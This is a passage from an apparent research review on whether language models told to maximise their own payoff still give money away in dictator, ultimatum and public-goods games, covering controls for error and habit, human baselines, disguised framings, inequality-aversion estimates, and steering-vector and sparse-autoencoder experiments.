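In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used a stronger instruction, telling every model to maximise its personal payoff, taking into account the other players' personalities and likely strategies. The prompt could also assign the model a selfish or cooperative personality. Three copies of the same model (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o) played ten rounds, and the prompt included the current round number. In each round, each player either contributed or kept 10 units.

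With the selfish personality, Claude contributed in about 2 percent of its decisions, Mistral in about 1 percent and GPT-4o in none. The results were the same in English and Vietnamese. At the usual human starting level and rate of decline, people's contributions would average about 38 percent over ten rounds, so Claude's human ratio is about 0.05 and the others' are lower.

The selfish characters in Huynh and colleagues' study almost never contributed, though one version of the game made contributing lose a player almost nothing. The study used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which with three players return 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97 units to each player for every unit contributed. At the highest multiplier, a player who contributes 10 units loses only a third of a unit, and each of the other two players gains 9.7. Even a slight concern for the others would make that worthwhile, so the selfish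 characters seem to have had next to none.

Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's 2 percent as a sign that its training left prosocial tendencies that the selfish prompt does not fully override. The number is too small to be strong evidence of this, particularly as they ran only eight games per condition with Claude and its results varied widely. Strategy could also explain it. Disagreement between selfish players' choices fell sharply after the first round, which suggests that most of the contributions came in that round. If all of them did, Claude would have contributed in about 20 percent of its first-round decisions and never again. One would expect a selfish player testing its partners to contribute at first and stop as soon as the others failed to match it.

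The goal had much less influence without the selfish personality. On average across the games, which appears to include both personalities, the models contributed in 40 to 60 percent of their decisions at first, about as often as would be expected of people, and had nearly stopped by the end. Some players with a cooperative personality kept contributing deep into the game, even though they were also told to maximise their own payoff. Their personality thus had more influence than the goal, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the dictator game and Claude Opus 4.8 in the ultimatum game. Cooperative players also contributed more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points.

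*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) set public-goods games in business settings where contributing was the ethical choice, but gave the models no explicit goal. Its results therefore show what models do by default when money and morals conflict, but can't show how much they would still contribute if told to maximise their own payoff.

### Games with a single round

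*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest test so far. It gave six recent models selfish goals and had them play a public-goods game once. Three players each decided whether to contribute one unit, and each unit contributed returned 0.5 to every player. Each player earned 1.5 if all three contributed and 1 if none did. A player who held back while the other two contributed earned 2.

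None of the models contributed. They also chose the selfish option in three similar games, including the prisoner's dilemma. This was true of small and large models, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. The earlier paper *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that reasoning models often kept their money while the others largely cooperated. On this test, the newer models are less generous than people given no instruction, some of whom contribute even in a final round.

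The same experiment provides good evidence that contributions in longer games are strategic. Tewolde and colleagues changed the games in four ways that can make cooperation profitable. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator or sign contracts that moved payments between them. The models then cooperated much more. Contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation in repeated games fell drastically when the partners kept changing. A generous model would cooperate without a contract, and its cooperation shouldn't depend so heavily on whether it will meet the same partner again.

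The models mostly justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. A second result doesn't depend on these explanations being accurate. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common, and under the four arrangements this made cooperation more frequent. If the cooperative models had been sacrificing their own earnings, they should have become rarer.

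As in other games with only two options, a slight tendency to give might not show up here. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale, in a one-round game where players could contribute 0 to 5 tokens. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave them the goal of maximising the final payout. Before choosing, the model saw public announcements, made up by the experimenters, of what every player, itself included, would contribute.

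A payoff maximiser would contribute nothing, whatever it or the other players had announced. Across this and five other games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. That figure doesn't measure generosity, because in some of the games keeping the promise was also the most profitable choice. The announcements also make any contributions harder to interpret. A model that promises 5 tokens and contributes them may care about the other players' earnings, or it may have learned to keep its word. If it contributed only because of the promise, it would contribute nothing without the announcement.

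## Generosity, strategy or error: experiments that tell them apart

A model that gives money away when told to be selfish may care about the other player's payoff, expect a return, misjudge its own payoff, or repeat an answer that is common in such situations. The gift looks the same in all four cases, so experimenters change who benefits from it, or who could repay it, and check whether the model still gives.

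| Reason for giving | Someone benefits but can't repay | No one benefits | Answers about which choice pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other's payoff | Gives | Keeps | Correct |
| Expecting a return | Keeps | Keeps | Correct |
| Misjudging its own payoff | May give | May give | Often wrong |
| Repeating a familiar answer | Gives its usual amount | Gives its usual amount | Can be correct |

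Behaviour can mix these reasons, and a model may understand a simple game but not a complicated one. Still, games in which giving benefits no one are especially useful, because neither generosity nor strategy would explain it. Economists built such games for people long before anyone tested language models.

### How much human giving is error

When self-interest predicts a contribution of zero in a public-goods game, every mistake looks like cooperation because players can't contribute less than zero. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate mistakes from kindness. He had 120 students play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round, 60 tokens per player and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. A third played the standard game. Another third played by the same rules, but Andreoni paid them by rank, with 95 cents for the highest earner in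 the group and 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents for the others.

Keeping everything was still the best way to earn money, but the five payments always added up to $4, so contributions could no longer make the group richer. Andreoni reasoned that people who contributed anyway had probably misunderstood the game. The remaining students learned their rank but received the standard payment, which shows the effect of knowing their rank alone.

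| Version | Share of tokens contributed | Players who contributed something |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 44% | 72% |
| Standard payment, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Payment by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni attributed 33 percent of the cooperation in the standard game to confusion and 43 percent to kindness. The other 23 percent disappeared when players were merely shown their rank, and could be due to either confusion or kindness. Confusion therefore accounts for between 33 and 57 percent of the cooperation. These percentages are shares of the players who contributed, not of the money contributed.

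Andreoni's method can overstate confusion, partly because payment by rank is harder to understand than the standard game. It also counts some deliberate giving as confusion. One student who was paid by rank understood the game and explained that he gave everything away to "give others a chance", but the method counts him as confused.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had each person play with three computers instead of other people, and the person knew this. Before each choice, the person saw how much the computers would contribute that round and was reminded that nothing could change it. People contributed 28.6 percent of their tokens with computers and 52.8 percent with other people, so Houser and Kurzban attributed 54 percent of the contributions in the ordinary game to confusion.

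That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some people may have contributed to save the experimenters money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they didn't believe the instructions. But the computer contributions were fixed and visible, which may have made the best choice easier to see and reduced confusion below its normal level. The samples were small, with 32 people in the computer version and 20 in the ordinary one.

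Both experiments found the most confusion at the start. Andreoni attributed 81 percent of cooperation to confusion in the first round, but only 14 percent in round ten. In the first round, Houser and Kurzban's players contributed 46 percent with computers and 62 percent with people, which would make about three quarters of what they contributed with people a mistake. The human baseline used earlier for models that answer once was 49 percent. If three quarters of that is error, people deliberately contribute only about 12 percent, and a model that contributes 10 percent on purpose is nearly as generous.

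Economists still disagree about why contributions fall over the rounds. Houser and Kurzban found that fading confusion could explain the whole decline in their game, and Burton-Chellew and West also favour learning as the explanation. Andreoni thought that many people first worked out the game, then tried to cooperate, and gave up when others didn't join in. In his earlier experiment, *Why Free Ride?* (1988), contributions recovered when he restarted the game. This supports his view, because people who had learned to keep their money should have continued to keep it after the restart.

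The 1988 experiment also tested whether people contribute for strategic reasons. They contributed in a similar pattern when they changed groups every round and so couldn't build a reputation. Hope of repayment is therefore not the main reason people contribute. Tewolde and colleagues found that models, by contrast, cooperate much less when their partners keep changing.

### Choosing a payoff when no one else is affected

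The simplest check for error is whether a model takes the money when no one else is affected. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, ran this check in December 2022 on four now-outdated OpenAI models. They offered each model between 10 and 1,000 tokens, meaning paid use of the model's own services. In one version, the model wrote how many tokens it wanted to accept. In the other, it received all of them if it wrote "0", but could refuse some by writing a larger number.

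The task had two versions because a model that merely copies a number from the prompt could look selfish by accident. This mattered for text-babbage-001, a small model that took the maximum in 37 percent of its valid answers when that meant writing the largest number, but in only 0.5 percent when it meant writing "0". The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum 87 percent of the time in the first version and 98 percent in the second, or 92 percent overall. The other three models took it 16 to 19 percent of the time overall.

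Johnson and Obradovich then gave the models a dictator game worded much like the refusal task. The model again received everything if it wrote "0", but could now share some of the tokens by writing a larger number. Text-davinci-003, which had almost never refused tokens, shared a median of 30 percent. A general failure to pursue its own payoff, or a reluctance to write "0", therefore can't explain its gifts. The weaker models shared 1 percent or less, usually a single token whatever the sum. These small gifts aren't good evidence of selfishness, because the weaker models seldom maximised their payoff in the refusal task either.

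The control doesn't show why text-davinci-003 shared. Its gifts clustered at zero and at half, a pattern that could come from either a concern for fairness or a familiar answer. It shared more with other AI models (32 to 36 percent) than with the experimenter (22 percent) or a charity (24 percent). A fixed habit wouldn't explain that difference, but the prompts for these recipients also differed in wording.

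None of the prompts told the models to be selfish, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they still share when given that instruction. The same control would be useful in experiments that do measure this. If Llama 3.1 8B, told to be selfish, also turned down money when no one else was affected, some of what it gave away in Zhang and colleagues' dictator game would probably be error.

### Pools that return nothing

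A public-goods game can help distinguish error from generosity and strategy if the experimenter sets the multiplier to zero. The pool then destroys whatever players contribute, so neither a generous player nor a strategic one would keep contributing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, had ten copies of GPT-3.5 play a public-goods game for 20 rounds and tested the model under different settings. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites their work as evidence that contributions can stay the same even when the pool returns nothing.

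Huang and colleagues also compared models in the standard game, using a score out of 100 that falls as players cooperate more. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 20, the 70-billion 91 and the 405-billion 97. The smallest is the model that kept giving in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Scores would rise steeply with size if small models contributed largely by mistake, but the larger models could also be less generous.

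The most detailed test with recent models is *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by Huynh and six colleagues. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Players never get their contributions back. If the pool reaches 120, every player keeps whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, a lottery destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Split equally, the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

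At *p* = 0 there is no loss to prevent, so a player who contributes *x* finishes with 40 − *x* whether or not the group reaches the target. Contributing is a dominated choice, as in the linear game, but here it doesn't raise anyone else's earnings either. Fear of the lottery can't explain it, and a player would gain nothing by persuading the others to contribute.

Six copies of the same model played ten games together for each prompt and risk level. The base prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach its target and mentioned twice that an equal split came to 2 units per player per round. The neutral wording removed the references to climate and obligation but kept the equal split. Neither version told the players what to want. The selfish version added an opening paragraph to the neutral wording, saying that the only thing that matters to the player is "your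 own final cash payoff". The table shows the average contribution out of 40 at zero risk.

| Model | Base prompt | Neutral wording | Selfish instruction | Players still contributing under the selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 7 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 18 of 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 of 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 42 of 60 |
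| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 60 of 60 |

Under the base prompt, four of the five models paid even though it achieved nothing, and three of them contributed close to an equal share of a target that no longer mattered. The neutral wording changed little, so a wish to help the climate or obey the word "must" isn't the main explanation. Under the selfish instruction, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing. The seven copies of Claude that still contributed gave only two or three units each. Qwen3 contributed much less, but Grok still gave away more than 90 percent of its money.

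Claude and Gemini could evidently see that contributing was pointless, since the added paragraph told them nothing new about the rules. Under the other prompts they probably weren't trying to maximise their payoff, and fell back on the obvious division of the target, which economists call a focal point because it stands out. But the paragraph may also have worked by making the models think about payoffs at all. The group's payoff would also be highest at zero risk if no one contributed, but the researchers didn't test a prompt that told players to maximise it. If that prompt had stopped the contributions too, the effect would be due to the clear goal rather than its selfishness.

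Grok's result is 36.7 units out of 40 away from the self-interest prediction, a larger gap than almost any in the dictator or ultimatum game. None of that gap is residual generosity, because no one receives anything. A model that gives up money when nobody benefits may do the same when somebody does, so a gap of this kind in the other games may not be generosity either.

### Contributions that could prevent a loss

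When the risk is above zero, contributing can protect the other players, so a contribution may again be generous. Under the selfish instruction, Claude contributed 19.8 units and Gemini 20.2 at 10 percent risk, about as much as at 90 percent. Human groups responded to the difference in risk in the original experiment with these rules, by Milinski and colleagues in 2008. Half the groups reached the target at 90 percent and none did at 10 percent.

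Generosity is a poor explanation for contributions at the lower risk. Suppose the other five players contribute 20 units each, for a total of 100. A player who adds 20 finishes with 20 for certain, while a player who adds nothing has a 90 percent chance of keeping 40, or 36 on average. Contributing therefore lowers the player's average payoff by 16. It raises the average payoff of each of the others from 18 to 20, a total gain of only 10, so even a player who valued the others' money as much as its own would keep the 40 units.

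A strong dislike of risk could justify the contribution, since 20 units for certain may seem better than a small chance of losing everything. This remains a possible explanation for Claude and Gemini, which both stopped contributing when the risk was zero. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved more like a player comparing average payoffs. Under the selfish instruction, it contributed 7.7 units at 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent risk. Without that instruction, it contributed about 20 at both levels.

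To find out whether the models knew which choice paid best, the researchers questioned one player per game in separate calls that couldn't affect its choices. They asked whether a player ends up with more cash on average by paying an equal share every round in a group that succeeds, or by keeping everything in a group that fails. Paying the share leaves more cash only when the risk is above 50 percent. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and Luna 84 percent. Yet the players who gave these answers contributed an average of 20.1 units at a risk of 10 percent and 20.3 at 90 percent.

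Qwen3 answered all 90 questions the same way: contributing nothing pays more, which is correct only at the lower risk. The Qwen3 players that were asked still contributed 18 units each. Grok also gave this answer every time in the first round, and still contributed about 30 units or more. So a mistaken belief that contributing pays better doesn't explain why either model contributed.

These answers are weaker evidence of error or habit than they seem, because the researchers asked the questions only under the base prompt. That prompt doesn't tell players to maximise their payoff, and a player can know which plan pays more and still prefer the other. The question also states both outcomes, so a model only has to compare them, whereas during the game it has to think of comparing them in the first place. It would be most informative to ask Grok the question at zero risk under the selfish instruction.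 A correct answer followed by a large contribution would rule out a simple misunderstanding of the payoffs.

### Partners who can't be influenced

If a model contributes because it expects a return, it should stop when it sees that its partners never respond. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also reports 1,000 games in which one model played with five scripted partners, again under the base prompt. In 500 of these games, the partners either always contributed 0 or always contributed 4. The most profitable plan is then to contribute nothing, because the model cannot change whether the group reaches the target. The models contributed something in all 500.

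But nobody told the models that their partners followed a script, so an early contribution could be a sensible way to find out how the others play. Later contributions are easier to interpret. If the five partners each contribute 4 per round, the pool is full by the end of round six at the latest, and further contributions can't help anyone. If the partners contribute nothing, the target is usually out of reach after six rounds, so further contributions can't help then either.

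Luna never contributed after that point, and Claude and Gemini wasted at most about one unit per game. All three models' earlier contributions could therefore be strategy or caution. Qwen3 wasted 12.1 units per game with partners who gave nothing and 8.1 with partners who gave 4. Grok wasted 11.1 and 16.2, respectively. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so some of this waste may come from addition errors.

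Addition can't explain why Grok's total contributions varied so much with its opening move. In the first round, when it had no information about its partners, Grok contributed 4 units in 103 of 200 games and 2 in the rest. It contributed an average of 38.0 units over the game when it opened with 4, but only 23.3 when it opened with 2. The opening move explained 74 percent of the variation in its totals, while the type of partner explained 2 percent and the risk 1 percent. Grok seems mostly to have repeated its first choice, which it could read in the game's history.

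Qwen3 had a different habit that could easily be mistaken for strategy. When six copies played together under the base prompt, they contributed 2 in almost every round and then nothing in the last, as a strategic player would in a linear public-goods game. In this game, however, the pool usually stood at 108 before the last round and needed one more round of contributions to reach the target. The copies reached it in 2 of 110 games, and would have reached it in all of them by repeating their previous move. Qwen3 also skipped the last contribution about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. A sudden drop in the final round, like the one in Llama 4's contributions to the linear game, therefore doesn't prove planning unless stopping benefits the player.

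### Estimating motives and mistakes together

Researchers can also vary the payoffs across hundreds of games, rather than removing one motive at a time, and test which combination of motives and mistakes best predicts the choices. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) took a similar approach to estimate people's altruism in public-goods games while allowing for error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied the idea to the open models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

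Leaving aside their terms for inequality and the environment, they assumed that a model values an outcome at

(1 − *θ*) × own payoff + *θ* × partner's payoff,

where *θ* measures altruism and runs from 0 to 1. They also estimated how reliably a model picks the option it values most, how often it chooses at random, how much it considers later rounds, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last move. These estimates cover strategy, error and one kind of habit alongside generosity. The prompt disclosed the rule that the scripted partner followed, so a model didn't have to guess how its partner would respond.

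The models largely followed selfish personas. Across three types of game, the average estimate of *θ*, the weight on the partner's payoff, was 0.05 for personas meant to give that payoff no weight and 0.93 for those meant to give it all the weight. A weight of 0.05 is too small to matter in most games. For example, if each token contributed returns 0.8 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.2 per token. Contributing is then worthwhile only if 0.8*θ* exceeds 0.2(1 − *θ*), which requires a *θ* above 0.2.

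Without a persona, the same models had a *θ* close to zero in the games but about one half when they chose between fixed payoffs for themselves and another person. Many of those choices resemble a dictator game. One stable level of concern for others can't produce both results. The difference may help explain why models often split money equally as dictators but contribute nothing to a common pool.

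The estimates can only reflect the motives included in the analysis. Abels and colleagues could detect a model that copies its own previous move, as Grok did, but not one that splits money equally because equal splits are common in its training data. Their method would probably classify that habit as altruism or a dislike of inequality, and a habit of contributing nothing as selfishness.

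## Changing the description of the game or the model's internal state

A model that splits money equally because equal splits are familiar may stop doing so when the game looks unfamiliar. Researchers have tested this by disguising the dictator game as a different kind of decision. To find out what a model's giving depends on, they have also altered its internal state while it answers.

### Playing the dictator or advising one

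In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran a dictator game with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In their version, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole sum, so a purely self-interested dictator would still offer nothing.

Each model gave about 40 answers to each of three descriptions of the game. In the first, the money was to be divided "between us", meaning the model and the user. In the second, the model was Player A, and in the third it was asked to help Player A decide. The offers below come from the study's regressions and apply to answers given without an explanation. The size of the sum made little difference.

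| Model (parameters) | Dividing with the user | Playing Player A | Advising Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109 billion) | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (14 billion) | 36% | 44% | 30% |
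| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14 billion) | 34% | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Phi 4 (14 billion) | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 (13 billion) | 51% | 54% | 53% |

As Player A, eight of the ten models gave about half. Gemma 3 gave nothing in any version, even without an instruction to be selfish.

Scout and the two Mistral Small models gave about half as Player A but recommended giving almost nothing as advisers. Cook and colleagues attribute the change to the role, but the adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A's "objective is to get the highest possible number of points", while the other two prompts include no goal. The reminder is in effect an instruction to be selfish on someone else's behalf, so the drop could come from the goal, the role or both. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, Llama 3.3 offered far less of a user's money than of its own when neither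 prompt included a goal, so the role alone can matter.

If we treat the adviser prompt as a selfish instruction and the Player A prompt as neutral, the surviving fraction is 2 percent for Scout and Mistral Small 3.1 and 11 percent for Mistral Small 3.2. It is 67 and 74 percent for the two reasoning versions of Phi 4, 90 percent for Mistral v0.3, and about 100 percent or more for OLMo 2 and Phi 4. The five models that kept most of their giving have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the three that lost most of it have at least 24 billion. This fits the earlier signs that small models are worse at turning a selfish goal into a selfish choice.

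Cook and colleagues used a "pie game" to check whether the models follow the rules. One player divides the money into two parts and the other chooses which part to take, so a selfish player divides it equally. All eight models they report on answered close to one half. But a model that always answers one half would also pass, so the check is informative mainly for Gemma 3, which switched from zero to one half when the rules made an equal split the selfish choice.

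They also assigned seven models 60 fictional personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The choice of persona explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 percent for every other model. Gemma 3 generally gave more with a persona than without one. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45 percent and justified it as a practical approach that matched its professional values.

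These personas consisted of ages, jobs, home towns and short character sketches, and none was designed to be selfish. A model that gives half both as a secretary and as an accountant is therefore not resisting an instruction to be selfish, and the result doesn't conflict with Phelps and Russell's finding that assigning GPT-3.5 a ruthless character cut its giving to almost nothing.

### The dictator game as a currency trade

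Cook and colleagues disguised the game by keeping the payoffs and changing the story. In the original prompt, two players "must divide a pot of $1000000", and the model has to say what Player A should choose for *p*, the share to offer. In the disguised version, a trader "holds a position worth $100,000 in EUR/USD currency pairs" and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of *p*. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price.

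Offers fell towards zero. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and OLMo 2's average fell from about half to roughly a tenth or less. Cook and colleagues also tried a sale of leftover yen to an acquaintance or a best friend, and two versions in which a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, but those results were less uniform. The figures below apply to small sums, because in one rental version some models offered a smaller share as the rent rose.

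| Model | Playing Player A | Selling yen to an acquaintance | Reducing the rent, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 39% | 22% and 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 16% | 23% and 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 13% | 26% and 28% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 53% | 16% and 6% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% and 12% |

Phi 4 still gave away half of its yen, and Gemma 3 became more generous when the game was about rent. One of the rental prompts asks the tenant to predict the landlord's offer, so the answers to that prompt are forecasts rather than choices. Cook and colleagues say they found their disguised versions of the game through a lot of trial and error, so the currency trade may be an unusually effective example.

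They attribute the lower offers partly to social distance, since people give less to strangers than to those they know. The yen version tests this directly by making the buyer either a best friend or an acquaintance. The difference between the two was at most about 2 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant for any model.

The currency trade has the same payoffs as the original game. If *p* is 0.4 and the position is worth $100,000, the trader gets $60,000 if the buyer accepts and $100,000 if the buyer refuses, just as Player A would. A buyer who accepts pays $60,000 for the position and so gains $40,000, the amount Player B would receive. In both cases, *p* = 0 guarantees the trader or Player A the most money.

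The two prompts differ in what counts as fair. Player A and Player B have to divide a common sum, and an offer of zero leaves Player B with nothing. The trader owns the position, and a discount of zero means the buyer pays the market price, which most people would call fair. A model that always chose the fair option could therefore give half in the original game and nothing in the trade. The disguised prompt also leaves the buyer's gain unstated and replaces a person with an institution. The lower offers show that giving depends on the description, but not that the models had been reciting results from the literature.

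The wording of a game can also affect a model's choices when it isn't meant to make the model selfish. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven economic tasks, including all three games, varying the framing and style but keeping the payoffs the same. They fitted a rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs in some versions, then tested it on another version. The rule often predicted worse than one fitted directly to that version. A measurement of residual generosity under one wording may therefore not hold under another.

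### How averse to inequality the models are

Cook and colleagues used the original game to estimate each model's inequality aversion, and concluded that it is higher in most models than in people. Part of that conclusion is sound, but the comparison with people contains a mistake.

They used a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula with random variation added. With *a* as the weight on being behind and *b* as the weight on being ahead, the value of offering a share *p* is

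*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *b* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *a* × max(2*p* − 1, 0),

and the probability of each offer is proportional to exp(*v*(*p*)/*λ*). A larger *λ* makes the choices more random. Cook and colleagues write alpha for the weight on being ahead and beta for the weight on being behind, which reverses Fehr and Schmidt's usage. They also report the estimates as natural logarithms. Phi 4's alpha of 0.394, for example, means that *b* is e^0.394, or 1.48.

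For people, Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis and give log values of −0.86 for alpha and −0.71 for beta. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) found mean weights of 0.426 on being behind and 0.290 on being ahead, with logs of −0.85 and −1.24. The −0.86 is therefore almost certainly the human weight on being behind, but Cook and colleagues compared it with the models' weight on being ahead. The −0.71 corresponds to a weight of 0.49, which matches neither average. A revised version of the meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), raised the averages to 0.467 and 0.331, which doesn't resolve the mismatch.

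With the correct human figure, the gap in *b* is larger. The estimates for every model except Maverick and Gemma 3 lie between 1.5 and 3.7, compared with about 0.3 for people. Maverick's is 0.17, and Gemma 3's could not be estimated because it always answered zero. But a weight above 1 is hard to believe. With a *b* of 1.48, a player who is ahead would gain from throwing a dollar away, because losing the dollar lowers their utility by 1 and narrowing the lead raises it by 1.48.

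Such high values are possible because the data can't determine all three numbers. Below an equal split, each increase in *p* raises the value at a rate of 2*b* − 1. Above an equal split, each increase lowers it at a rate of 1 + 2*a*. Since the formula divides everything by *λ*, the choices reveal only

(2*b* − 1)/*λ* and (1 + 2*a*)/*λ*.

Many combinations of *b*, *a* and *λ* produce the same two ratios. For example, Phi 4's reported estimates are *b* = 1.48, *a* = 1.82 and *λ* = 0.31, but *b* = 0.92, *a* = 0.50 and *λ* = 0.135 would predict almost exactly the same offers, with much milder preferences and less randomness.

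The choices show whether *b* is above one half, because *λ* is always positive and so doesn't affect the sign of 2*b* − 1. Eight models are above one half, and the human average is below it. This supports the claim that these models act as if they disliked being ahead more than the average person does. The data don't show how much more, or whether the models dislike being behind more than people do.

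### Steering a model towards fairness or selfishness

Changing the prompt is an indirect way to change what happens inside a model. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Steering changes those numbers directly and takes four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait of interest, such as fairness or selfishness.
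2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
3. Subtract one set from the other and combine the differences across pairs. The result is a direction, often called a steering vector or control vector.
4. Give the model a new prompt and add a multiple of that direction to its activations while it answers.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (5, 2) after a selfish prompt and (3, 6) after a fair one. The direction from selfish to fair is (−2, 4). If a new prompt produces (4, 3), adding half of that direction changes it to (3, 5). Subtracting it would push the model towards selfishness.

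Cook and colleagues paired "You are a rationally optimizing agent" with "You are a fair and equitable agent", along with similar phrases, and used the currency trade for every pair. They applied the resulting direction to the ordinary dictator game. Steering the models towards optimisation shifted offers towards zero, and steering them towards fairness shifted offers towards one half. Even Gemma 3 began to share when the steering was strong enough. In the currency trade itself, the shifts were mostly slight.

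The direction worked on a game that wasn't used to build it, so it probably captures something broader than one story about currency. But a "rationally optimizing" agent isn't necessarily selfish, so the direction may combine selfishness with calculation. Cook and colleagues didn't build a separate direction for each.

Making a model selfish can be harder than making it generous. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5 7B from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, each given under both altruistic and non-altruistic prompts. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism. Weak steering away from altruism lowered gifts slightly, but stronger steering raised them again. At extreme settings, the model's reasoning stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English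 and Chinese.

Prompts that encouraged self-interest produced about the same altruism ratings and internal measurements as no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. In the second case, a selfish instruction could change something in the model without removing whatever makes it give.

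They also built a direction in the model's internal state for what it expects from others, and found it partly distinct from the direction for its own altruism. This could help separate two possible reasons for a high offer in the ultimatum game: generosity and the expectation that a low offer would be rejected. An experimenter could change only the expectation and measure how far offers fall.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects of steering varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of those intended.

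### Features behind generous and selfish answers

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for smaller components of the difference between generous and selfish prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the model they also used in their dictator games. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a very large set. Each feature is a fixed direction, and many correspond to a recognisable idea.

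For each feature, they measured how far the model's activations moved along that feature's direction when they changed "selfish" to "generous" in the prompt. They repeated this with the eight reworded pairs of prompts and kept only features that ranked highly and moved the same way in all nine pairs. From these they took the top 2,048, or 0.024 percent of all features.

They then sorted the features by the tasks that activated them. One group of 328 was relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and another group of 327 on quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. They call these groups System 2 and System 1, after a theory of human thinking, but caution that the labels don't mean the model thinks as people do.

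To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues left the word "generous" in the prompt but set the activations of selected features to the values they had under the selfish prompt.

| Features swapped under the generous prompt | Fall in average giving |
|---|---|
| 328 reasoning features | 10.3 points |
| 327 quick-judgment features | 1.0 point |
| Random unclassified features, equal in number | 0.6 points |

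The comparison groups matter because any interference with a model might change its answers. The effect came almost entirely from the reasoning features. Swapping features from the generous prompt into the selfish one raised giving in a similar pattern. The 10.3-point fall is 38 percent of the 27-point gap in giving between the two prompts, so much of the gap comes from outside the reasoning features or depends on several groups changing together.

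The features may influence the answer more directly than the word "altruism" suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that some features make the model more likely to output "zero" or "0", while others promote "split", "equal" or "50". Swapping features linked to such words changed giving substantially, but swapping features linked to emotional words such as "sad" or "happy" had little effect. A feature that promotes "0" could lower a gift without representing any attitude towards the other player.

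They next combined the 655 classified features into a steering direction and applied it under a neutral prompt. Steering towards generosity moved gifts towards an equal split, and steering towards selfishness moved them towards zero. Steering also changed gifts when each dollar given was worth as little as 25 cents or as much as $4 to the recipient.

Contributions to a four-player common pool with a marginal per-capita return of 0.5 also rose or fell with the steering, as did offers in the ultimatum game. The largest reported change was in the trust game, where one player sends money, the amount is tripled, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent with generous steering and 2.8 percent with selfish steering.

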